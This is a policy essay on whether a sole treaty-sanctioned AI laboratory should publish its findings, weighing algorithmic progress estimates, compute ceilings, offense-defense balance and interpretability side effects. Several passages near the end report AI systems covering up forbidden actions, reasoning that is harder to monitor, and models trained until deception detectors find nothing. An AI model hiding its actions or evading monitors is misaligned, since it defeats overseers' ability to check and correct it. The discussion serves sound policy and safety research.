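In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that illustrates the problem. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling that MAGIC's designers also suggested. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are powerful Nvidia AI chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

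The draft would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues concede is "normally a bad idea". They give three reasons:

- Developers need about three times less computation each year to reach a given ability. To hold outsiders at the same ability, the 10²⁴ ceiling would have to fall to 10²² in a little over four years. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be enough, and inspectors could not decently monitor those.
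- Progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, for example, may have cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A steady trend would give governments time to react, but a jump might give them very little.
- Somebody might find a way of building AI that differs from today's methods and needs far less computation, in which case a ceiling on training would hardly matter.

MIRI's draft would ban the riskiest research for everyone, whereas a sole laboratory would be doing much of it. All three problems could therefore start with one of the laboratory's papers.

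To illustrate how much a paper might matter, suppose that outsiders, including those who cheat, cannot use more than 10²⁴ FLOP without inspectors noticing, and that a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP with present methods. Outsiders would then need methods 1,000 times more efficient to build one unnoticed. If methods improve by a factor *r* each year, the gap closes after ln(1,000) ÷ ln(*r*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

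Outsiders who improve threefold each year close a 1,000-fold gap in about 6.3 years. If the laboratory publishes one advance that gives a 7.2-fold improvement, the gap shrinks at once to 139-fold, and outsiders improving at the same rate close it in about 4.5 years. If the laboratory withholds its methods and outsiders improve only 1.5-fold a year on their own, they need about 17 years.

The factors of 3 and 7.2 come from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation relating each model's errors in predicting text to its size, its training data and its publication date. In their preferred version, the computation needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an improvement of about 2.7 times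 a year, often rounded up to three. Across that interval, outsiders in the example would take from under 4 years to almost 12. The estimate of 7.2 for the transformer is also uncertain, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

The factor of 1.5 is an assumption about outsiders' progress without the laboratory's papers, since nobody has measured progress under such a treaty. Their actual pace would depend partly on leaks and on how quickly they rediscover what the laboratory withholds.

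The example may exaggerate the effect of one publication. The threefold rate already includes big advances such as the transformer, which accounts for about a fifth of the total gains. A 7.2-fold advance saves outsiders the full 1.8 years only if they would not have found it themselves in that time.

But the effect of a publication also depends on how fast outsiders are progressing on their own. The same advance saves them 1.8 years if their methods improve threefold each year, and 4.9 years if they improve only 1.5-fold. If a laboratory kept nearly everything secret, outsiders would progress more slowly, so each advance it did publish would save them more time.

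Outsiders would also have existing models to start from, which the example leaves out. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed ceiling. A developer cannot recall weights after releasing them (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). A violator could improve such a model with a newly published method, without repeating the original training. Papers on the later stages of training might therefore be more dangerous than the example suggests. Scher and colleagues have a similar worry about advances that make better use of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

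### What newer estimates do to the example

Fast progress would have disturbing consequences even without a treaty. Depending on how fast progress really is, novices might be able to afford to train a model that helps make biological weapons soon after the first such model appears, according to *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

Estimates published since 2024 are mostly higher, and they disagree widely. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put scores from 38 tests on one scale to compare old and new models. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by a single recipe, to estimate how much ability rises with computation alone, and attributed the remaining improvement across models to better methods. Their central estimate was that methods improved sixfold each year, but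 estimates based on the three families ranged from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates that better methods make training 3, 3.5 or 10 times more efficient each year. The first estimate covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a language model learns to predict text, while the other two cover the whole training process. The paper also reports that better methods cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

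MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure. For each level of ability, it tracks the least training computation any developer has used to reach it. One commenter on the LessWrong copy considered 60 an overestimate but thought 3 too low for this kind of progress.

The MIRI measure is in one way the most relevant, because a violator would be trying to catch up. But followers can catch up through distillation as well as by reading papers. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Withholding papers would not prevent this if the laboratory let the public use its models.

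The table applies some of these rates to the same gap of 1,000.

| Yearly improvement | Source of the rate | Years to close the gap | Years saved by publishing an advance worth 7.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Assumption | 17.0 | 4.9 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues (2024), rounded up | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 times | Highest estimate listed by Cunningham and colleagues | 3.0 | 0.9 |
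| 60 times | MIRI | 1.7 | 0.5 |

A treaty ceiling expected to hold for six years might thus hold for less than two. At the highest rates, it would fail quickly whatever the laboratory did, and withholding a single paper would delay that by only months. Secrecy about individual advances is most useful if outsiders make slow progress, and the treaty itself might slow them down.

All these rates come from years in which developers published a good deal and used more computation every year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for the leading language models at five times a year. A ceiling would end that growth for outsiders. The laboratory would probably also have better AI systems to help with its research. Cunningham and colleagues concluded from a rough calculation that such help cannot yet make AI progress accelerate without more researchers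 or computers, but that the effect is getting stronger. If it keeps growing, the laboratory's unpublished methods could move further ahead of what outsiders know, and a later decision to publish would release more at once.

### Do the gains appear only at large scale?

Some recent research suggests that many of the laboratory's methods would help little below the ceiling. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the total gain of about 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024. They trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much computation each one saved. Together, the improvements they tested reduced computation by less than a factor of ten. Published estimates for other improvements added another factor of less than ten. At small scale, they could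 therefore account for a factor of less than 100.

Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that matter more as models get bigger. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older design for language models. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training computation for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold saving for an early version of the transformer. A better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data also saved more at larger scales. With both improvements included, they could explain a total saving of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

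If an old method works better as computation grows, somebody comparing new models with old ones may mistake the improvement for a series of new inventions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* draws this lesson from the paper and says the apparent gains would have been much smaller if developers had not kept using more computation. The threefold rate may therefore be far too high for outsiders under a fixed ceiling on computation. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings of Gundlach's team as 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. The lower figure happens to match the slow case in the example.

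This weakens the case for secrecy, but probably not by much, because a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP still leaves room for large gains. That ceiling is nearly 80 times the 2023 budget at which Gundlach and colleagues estimated gains in the thousands. The transformer would have been extremely valuable to an outsider working under it. On these grounds, the only methods safe to publish would be those that are useful only well above 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody knows what share of future methods that will be.

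The evidence is also thin. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the estimates for 2023 extrapolate a trend across a roughly millionfold increase in computation. The experiments cover improvements only up to 2023, before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth up to ten times more pretraining computation, though these models cost more to run. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether progress depends on scale.

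The earlier study by Ho and colleagues gives another reason to doubt the example. They never directly observed a gain of 10,000, let alone 22,000, and they warned that their results do not show that very small models can match much larger ones. Outsiders might run out of useful improvements before closing a gap of 1,000, in which case the ceiling would hold for much longer.

Publishing an idea can also do more harm when the idea's value depends on scale. A researcher who can run only small experiments may see a modest gain and drop an idea that would have been very valuable in a bigger model. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* reports a review which found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of computation to develop and test. Under a ceiling, outsiders would probably miss some of these ideas, even ones that would help them at 10²⁴ FLOP. If the laboratory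 published such an idea, it would give them something they could hardly have found themselves.

The laboratory could settle much of this by experiment. Before deciding whether to publish a method, it could train models with and without it at 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. The pair of runs at the 10²⁴ ceiling would use 0.2 per cent as much computation as a single 10²⁷ FLOP run. A method that saved no computation at any of those sizes would be a reasonable candidate for publication, although it could still help a violator who had hidden enough chips to train above the ceiling.

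### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Publishing a method can help defenders as well as attackers, so the amount of computation it saves does not settle whether publication would do more harm than good. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what decides which side gains more. It followed a dispute about GPT-2. OpenAI had delayed releasing the model's largest versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Several researchers who favoured full release borrowed their arguments from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders because a programmer can usually fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet.

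In Shevlane and Dafoe's model, a publication helps attackers if they could not easily have got the knowledge elsewhere and have the skill and resources to use it. It most helps people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. How much defenders gain depends on whether they already knew of the danger, whether a good defence exists, how many more people will look for one, and how expensive it is to put in place.

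The harm from publication varies by field. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge would help a government build a bomb but would not help anyone defend against one. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key and its lock, and the only complete fix was to replace all the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that misuse of AI often resembles the lock case, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Programs that detect fakes help somewhat, but attackers can train their systems to evade them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publication does in computer security.

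Under a monopoly, outsiders could not run the largest experiments, so even expert teams would often be unable to discover what the laboratory had found. This would extend the Goldilocks zone upwards. But outsiders would still need chips and skilled staff to use a published method, which rules out most criminals. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. Published methods would probably mainly help governments, and perhaps a few rich organisations, that had hidden chips and hired some of those people.

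Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers who are considering a risky publication to ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. They reject the common defense that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. For a sole laboratory, asking what the whole field should do is nearly the same as asking what it should do itself, because its policy would govern all research at the frontier.

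Defending against illegal training mostly means finding the chips and stopping the project. Inspectors would need to know how small a dangerous training run could be, but they could learn that from a members-only release. Publishing the method to everybody would add little, except for governments outside the treaty that wanted to watch their neighbours. By this model, publishing a general method that works below the ceiling would usually help attackers more than defenders.

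Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left all benefits other than security out of their model, and said that the model should be only one part of a decision about publication.

### The case for publishing

A method that reduced the computation a violator needed would do the same for everyone else. If an advance cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, a university or hospital could train a better model under the ceiling, or the same model with about a seventh of the computation. The laboratory could seldom limit this benefit to lawful users because, as Bostrom pointed out, most basic AI research has no particular application.

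The benefit of publishing is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues cite a European Commission study which found that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the European Union's economy, and another which projected that open-source software would contribute about 2.2 per cent of national income in the long run. They admit that evidence about openly released AI models is limited, and neither figure isolates research on AI methods. Many people would benefit from the laboratory's work by using its models, without knowing how it had trained them. Secrecy would mainly harm those who want to build their own models, for instance in languages or specialities that the laboratory neglected.

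Member states could lower the ceiling on training compute before they published a method. If the method made training 7.2 times more efficient, they would cut the ceiling from 10²⁴ to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Lawful developers could then train models as capable as those allowed now, using much less compute, but no more capable. The lower ceiling would restrain violators only if inspectors could find correspondingly smaller groups of chips. Repeated cuts would soon make the permitted groups too small for inspectors to detect violations.

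Another argument for openness is that it prevents a few people from controlling AI. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who said the best defence was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". Publishing methods would do less for this aim under a monopoly than in a free market, since nobody outside the laboratory could lawfully use them to train a model above the ceiling. Bostrom also observed that computing power matters more once everyone has the same algorithms, and the treaty would give the laboratory most of that power.

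Published methods would still offer some protection if one government seized the laboratory, because other governments that understood the methods could build a rival more quickly. Members-only release would give member states this protection, but non-members would get it only from publication. The same knowledge would be dangerous if the treaty collapsed for some other reason, because many governments would then start a race at nearly the same level, which is the situation Bostrom feared. The value of this protection therefore depends on whether people fear abuse of the monopoly more than its collapse.

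Defenders also need warning of what new models can do. A bank should know if they can break into its computers, and a health ministry should know if they can help design a virus, but neither needs to know how to train them. Bostrom similarly distinguished openness about abilities, goals and plans, which would help society prepare, from openness about code and technical details, which would do less to help society prepare and more to help competitors. A sole laboratory could publish what its models can do while withholding the methods that gave them those abilities.

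Publishing results without methods still carries some risk. Bostrom cites a simple mathematical model in which developers take more risks when they know more about one another's progress, even though they learn nothing technical. An impressive test result might also persuade a government to start a hidden project, as Perón's false claim about fusion prompted real programmes. But withholding results would deprive defenders of warnings, and a hidden project that knew only the result would still have to find the method.

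Bostrom's best argument for sharing more than test results is that outsiders without the laboratory's hopes for a system may notice safety problems that its staff have missed. Developers find out fairly quickly if a system is less capable than they thought, but they can wrongly believe for a long time that it is safe. To check a safety claim, however, outsiders may need to know a good deal about how the laboratory built the system, including some of the methods it would most like to withhold.

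## Can safety and interpretability findings be published without spreading capability?

The simplest rule for a sole laboratory would be to publish its safety research and withhold its capability research. Google DeepMind already seems to lean that way, and the opening of fusion research suggests that rivals gain from sharing work on problems nobody has solved. But someone has to decide which kind of research a paper contains, and the researchers' intentions are a poor guide because work meant to improve safety can also advance capability.

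### How safety work has made models more capable

The best-known safety technique that also improved capability is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the original model to give answers that the reward model rates highly. Safety researchers developed the method to get AI systems to do what people want when nobody can write the goal as a formula. It also made chatbots useful, because models that had only learned to continue a text now answered questions. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give RLHF as their example of a safety technique that also improves performance.

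This gain in capability was hard to avoid, because people prefer answers that are correct and clear as well as obedient, so training on their preferences rewards skill. A laboratory that published all its safety research would have released RLHF. Doing so could weaken a limit on training compute, because developers apply RLHF after a model's initial training, and outsiders could use it on models they had already downloaded. But RLHF also made models easier to direct, so publishing it was not clearly a mistake.

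Interpretability research has had side effects too. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes small components of transformers, called induction heads, that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If a story has already mentioned "Inspector Okafor", an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" after the next "Inspector". Olsson and colleagues argued that these components might account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt, though they had strong causal evidence only for small, simple models and correlations for larger ones. They presented this kind of research as a possible route to safer AI.

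Before the end of that year, other researchers had used the idea to design a competitor to the transformer. Transformers rely on attention, which compares each word with the others, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. State space models instead keep a running summary of the text, so their computation grows almost in proportion to its length, but they were worse at language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, gave small models two exercises of the kind that Olsson's team had linked to learning from a prompt. In one, the model had to recall which symbol had followed a special marker. A model with attention scored 100 per cent, while two existing state space models scored 36 and 7 per cent. Guessing would score 5 per cent.

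Fu and colleagues then designed a new component, H3, that could do both exercises and closed most of the gap with transformers on ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer of the same size and 24 or more for the older state space models. When the team put two attention layers back in, perplexity fell to 19.6, below the transformer's.

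Poli, Massaroli and colleagues went further in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), which introduced a design called Hyena. They chose their test tasks from work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations, and cited Olsson's paper among others. With 335 million weights, Hyena matched a transformer while using 20 per cent less training compute.

Both papers therefore credit interpretability, although it deserves only part of the credit. *Zoology* (2023) calls the use of such findings to build new models "mechanistic design", but it traces one of the exercises, associative recall, back to research from 1969. Olsson's team mainly gave designers a reason to think that this exercise mattered.

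The gain was also modest compared with those in the previous section. A 20 per cent saving would bring a hidden project forward by a little over two months if its methods were improving threefold a year, or by six to seven months if they were improving 1.5-fold. It is hard to say whether today's leading models draw on H3 or Hyena, since their developers disclose so little about how they build them. Interpretability may also have had influence beyond these two papers. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts, who counts informal analysis as interpretability, credits long study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements".

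### Do safety tests measure safety?

Measurement might separate the two kinds of research even if intentions cannot. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far common safety tests measure anything other than general ability. They recorded the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test. After adjusting the table so that every column had the same average and spread, they found the direction *v* in which the models differed most, and gave model *i* the capability score (*Bv*)ᵢ. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between the models.

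They checked whether each safety test ranked the models in the same order as their capability did. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean an identical order, and −100 per cent a reversed order. They scored every test so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 88.8% |
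| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| TAP | Resists automated attempts to get round its safeguards | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

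For comparison, pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 per cent as low, and concluded that around half of the safety tests largely measured capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

They also found that the name of a research topic was a poor guide to how closely its results tracked accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. Across language models, the Brier score, one standard measure of calibration, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy. Root-mean-square calibration error, another measure, had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent. A publication board that approved "calibration research" as a category would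 not know whether the results it was approving were closely tied to accuracy.

These figures show whether more capable models get better safety scores, but a laboratory deciding what to publish needs to know whether its safety method makes a model more capable. To find out, it would have to train the same model with and without the method and compare the two versions' safety and capability scores. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a safety test report its correlation with capability. A single laboratory could also ask for a with-and-without comparison whenever staff wanted to publish a training method.

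The laboratory would need a check like this because its publication rule would create new reasons to mislabel work. Ren and colleagues describe researchers who present capability work as safety work to please funders, and companies that do so for publicity. If the laboratory published only safety research, scientists who wanted readers and reputations would be tempted to do the same. Managers could also label an embarrassing safety result as capability research to keep it secret.

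The study's models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer models also become less safe in some ways as they become more capable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers cannot fix such problems just by making models more capable, so research on them is less likely to be capability research presented as safety research.

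### MAGIC's warning about limited systems

Nearly all of MAGIC's work would count as safety research, since its staff would try to build AI whose abilities have known limits. Hausenloy and colleagues mention systems that imitate the steps of human reasoning, and others that keep the part that models the world separate from the parts that plan and act. They accept that such designs cannot compete with ordinary large models that have more computing power.

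A violator would therefore have little use for a complete limited system, but might well want parts of it. Suppose MAGIC's engineers get a small model to do the work of one ten times its size by surrounding it with readable programs that handle memory and planning. Someone else could attach those programs to the largest model available and leave out the limits. This danger is the reason for the advice to vet MAGIC's findings before even researchers from signatory countries see them. A member state could itself cheat, and its universities and companies would lawfully run models up to the ceiling.

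The warning is a thought experiment, and Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they have little evidence that safer designs of this kind would work. But it shows that members-only release would not remove the problem of side effects. They suggest that MAGIC could instead be a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, to limit the harm that secrecy does to safety research. The network could pursue several approaches without publishing, but it would be somewhat less secure.

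### What could rivals safely share?

Bucknall and colleagues looked at the same problem from the side of governments that distrust each other, with the United States and China as their main case. They identified four risks in working together on AI safety:

- The research could advance what AI can do everywhere.
- It could help a rival catch up with the country that is ahead.
- It could expose secrets about other technology. To estimate what AI could do to a country's digital networks, for example, researchers may need a detailed description of those networks.
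- It could give a rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in jointly written software.

They then considered four areas in which governments already cooperate or researchers have urged them to.

| Area | Why sharing may be fairly safe | Where it becomes risky |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | They confirm claims that somebody has already made | Inspectors may learn about chips and security systems |
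| Shared protocols | They write down what all parties already know | Governments may shape standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | Common testing software need reveal nothing sensitive | Computers and general tools also serve capability research |
| Evaluations | Measuring a model does not in itself improve it | Ways of drawing out a model's best performance do improve it |

Of the research areas compared, verification mechanisms and protocols looked safest to publish. A method for confirming how much computing power a training run used does not improve the resulting model. Governments can also agree in advance on what inspectors may see. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But some mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a specification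 could reveal properties its own developers had not known about. A rival might also build a flaw into a verification tool that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, so openness would make the tools more secure.

Evaluations are harder to publish without spreading capability, because testers have to get a model's best performance to learn how much harm it could do. On many tasks, they could once do this by telling the model to "think step by step", and developers later built that instruction into some products. A precise test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to create that ability a way to measure progress. The laboratory could publish scores and a general description of its tests, and show the full procedure only to approved checkers.

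Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of the four areas, and they do not say that governments should avoid cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations. They also did not assess interpretability or methods of training models to behave. Protocols are safe to share partly because they contain little that is new, and verification shows whether someone kept a promise but does not make any AI system behave better. The ranking therefore leaves out much of what a sole laboratory would discover.

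The comparison with rival governments is also only partly apt. Member states would have no separate frontier programmes, so they would worry less about helping one another catch up, though publication could still help governments outside the treaty. The danger of sabotage would grow, because staff from many countries would work on the same systems.

### Nuclear locks as a precedent

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union, its main enemy, the basic designs of permissive action links, safety devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on research by Jeffrey Ding, this was possible because both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing an accidental war, and because the early devices were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive facts about their weapons.

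The first condition could well hold for AI. If a hidden project is going to build a dangerous system anyway, people everywhere are safer when the project can control that system. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states might share a reliable way to stop an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval.

The second condition is harder to meet. RLHF changes the model itself and improves its answers, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Explaining a safety method may also reveal much of how the laboratory trains its models. The closest equivalents to the early locks are probably controls outside the model, such as limits on who can start it or copy its weights.

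The recipient matters too. The Americans shared the designs with one government, the Soviet Union, which already had nuclear weapons. A published paper also reaches people who have not yet built anything dangerous, some of whom may be holding back because they fear losing control of what they build. Bucknall and colleagues note that a safety advance can make a system more suitable for use. A method that made illegal AI easier to control might therefore make it more attractive to build.

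### The dispute over publishing interpretability

H3 helped start an argument among safety researchers about whether to keep publishing interpretability research at all. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, set out both sides and collected opinions. They thought publication was good by default because making AI safe will probably take many people building on one another's work, newcomers cannot join a field they cannot read about, and authors are more careful when they expect critics.

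Against this, they described three ways interpretability could increase capability. It might directly produce a better model, although they knew of no attempt to make models more interpretable that had also made them more capable. It might inspire someone else's design, as happened with H3 and Hyena, whose authors confirmed the influence. Or it might let developers see sooner whether a model had learned what they wanted, so they could improve it faster.

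Hobbhahn and Chan admitted that interpretability had so far added very little to capability, but they thought its value for safety and its side effects on capability would probably grow together. Researchers who understood models well enough to detect deception reliably would probably also understand them well enough to build better ones. One contributor expected that understanding models as well as safety requires would carry a high risk of "massive capability improvements". Hobbhahn and Chan also thought that a few findings would account for most of the good and most of the harm, so a laboratory that had safely published several minor results would have learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

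They recommended showing risky work to a small trusted group first and publishing the rest widely. They thought that basic insights into how models work carry the most risk, tools for detecting something inside a model carry less, and further examples of something already known carry very little.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wanted a large field that included academics, and thought worrying about indirect effects was too hard and paralysing to be worthwhile. Stephen Casper pointed out that many techniques for making models more interpretable also make them perform worse, and that publishing those techniques may be especially valuable. Nate Soares of MIRI would have preferred a large community that shared findings freely among its members and kept them from everyone else. In the comments on the Alignment Forum copy, one person defended publishing the induction heads research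 because it could draw many researchers into useful safety work. Another, who admired the research, replied that publishing it had still probably been "pretty harmful", since it also inspired model designs like Hyena.

With a single laboratory, a treaty that limited release to members could create something very like the "magic coordination powers" that Soares said his closed community would need. The treaty would also weaken the objection that most readers of a machine-learning paper want to build more capable systems, since they could not lawfully do so above the ceiling. But Nanda's point would still hold, because outside academics could not contribute to a field they could not read about. The laboratory's own capability researchers would also see every interpretability finding, and could use it to build stronger models even if nothing leaked.

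The research itself has also changed since 2023. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how models work. Lindsey writes that the team now focuses more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring a model's internal activity for intentions it does not write down, and investigating bad behaviour after the event, such as attempts by AI systems to cover up actions their developers had forbidden. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind.

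By Hobbhahn and Chan's reasoning, this should reduce side effects, because the teams are doing less of the work most likely to inspire new designs. But it makes another of Hobbhahn and Chan's concerns more pressing. If a laboratory publishes its best tool for detecting deception, developers may train models until the tool finds nothing and end up with models that deceive in ways it misses. Hobbhahn and Chan advised keeping some safety tests in reserve, and a laboratory that relied on detection tools every day would have a stronger reason to follow that advice.

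Anthropic has nevertheless continued to publish. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026) described an improved tool for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its processing, and released the code. Their version incorporates an improvement that had appeared on the public forum LessWrong. So a company with strong commercial reasons for secrecy still finds it worthwhile to release some interpretability tools.

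### Who would use the findings?

The value of publishing safety research depends on whether anyone outside the laboratory could use it. The largest group of users would be people who build or run permitted systems. A model below the ceiling can still give a patient dangerous advice or steer a vehicle badly, so its developer would want monitors, tests and training methods that work on models of that size. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's online demonstration uses Alibaba's Qwen model, which shows that such tools can work on models from companies other than the one that invented them.

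So far, however, these builders have made little use of interpretability. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues say in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that many findings go unused in medical AI and autonomous systems because nobody can certify that they are valid. They cite two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare. Builders would have the same difficulty if the laboratory published only its conclusions. They would need enough detail to test a method on their own models.

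To judge the laboratory's safety claims, independent checkers would need the tools too. They could get them under an agreement that keeps the most sensitive parts private, but a hospital or small company could not easily do the same.

Academic researchers would be the most likely to contribute something in return, but the ceiling might prevent them from seeing the most important problems. One such problem is that Mythos 5.2 can solve tasks without written reasoning. A university that could study only weaker models might not know about it, or might test a solution on a model that hardly showed it. If the laboratory published what it had observed, academics would at least know what to work on. Hausenloy and colleagues also suggest a "compute bank", which would let outsiders use MAGIC's computers remotely while MAGIC monitored what the computers were used for.

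Methods for controlling systems far more capable than people would have few lawful users outside the laboratory, because nobody else could legally build such systems. Academics might improve the methods and checkers might find mistakes in them, but otherwise the main outside users would be illegal projects. The laboratory would then have to decide whether it wanted those projects to be safer, which is the choice the Americans faced with nuclear locks.

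### Sorting safety work by benefit and side effect

The table sorts the main kinds of safety research by who outside the laboratory would benefit and how much each kind might add to capability. The capability estimates are rough judgements based on the cases above, since nobody has measured these effects across the field.

| Kind of work | Who outside would benefit most | Capability side effect | Other danger in publishing |
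|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying computing use and other treaty promises | All governments and inspectors | Very small | Details of particular sites could help violators hide |
| Protocols, incident definitions and security standards | Builders and regulators | Very small | Governments may bend them for advantage |
| Monitors and tools for reading a model's internal activity | Builders, checkers and academics | Probably small | Developers may train models to pass them |
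| Defences against misuse | Builders | Probably small | Detailed accounts of failing safeguards can help misuse |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Checkers | Moderate if they include ways to draw out performance | They may contain secrets or give violators a target |
| General explanations of how models work | Academics | Usually small, occasionally large | The effects are hard to foresee |
| Training models on people's preferences | Builders | Can be large | It makes illegal systems more usable |
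| Designs for limited systems | Builders | Possibly large, but untested | Others may copy the parts and drop the limits |

For the first two kinds, "publish safety" is a sound rule, provided the laboratory leaves out the details of particular sites. The rule also works fairly well for monitors and defences, where the main danger is that someone will get round them. The laboratory could often deal with that by keeping some tests private or by delaying publication until it has repaired a weakness.

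The rule is least reliable for training methods and new designs. The laboratory should treat these as capability research until it has compared models built with and without them. It could then publish a method that improved safety scores and left general ability unchanged, but a method like RLHF would need the same scrutiny as any other way of making models more useful.

General explanations of how models work are harder to test in this way, because the side effect comes from something another person invents later. Olsson's team could not have measured in 2022 how its work on induction heads would affect capability, since H3 did not yet exist. Before publishing a finding, the laboratory could ask its own model designers whether it gave them ideas, but they would have to be free to say yes without preventing their colleagues from publishing.

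## How long could the laboratory's findings be kept secret?

Keeping a finding secret is useful only while outsiders don't have it. Hausenloy and colleagues, who designed MAGIC, thought that could be a long time. They wrote that "with sufficient motivation and resources, secret information can stay secret." As evidence, they cited the American military, which hid the nature of the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1946 although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak.

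The dates overstate how long the project stayed secret, since the War Department published the Smyth Report in August 1945. Whether the claim holds also depends on which country was trying to find out. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, an official American history, says that rumours reached Germany and Japan but that no German or Japanese spy got inside the project. But in September 1941, Soviet intelligence heard about British and American plans for a bomb, almost a year before the US Army set up the organisation that built it.

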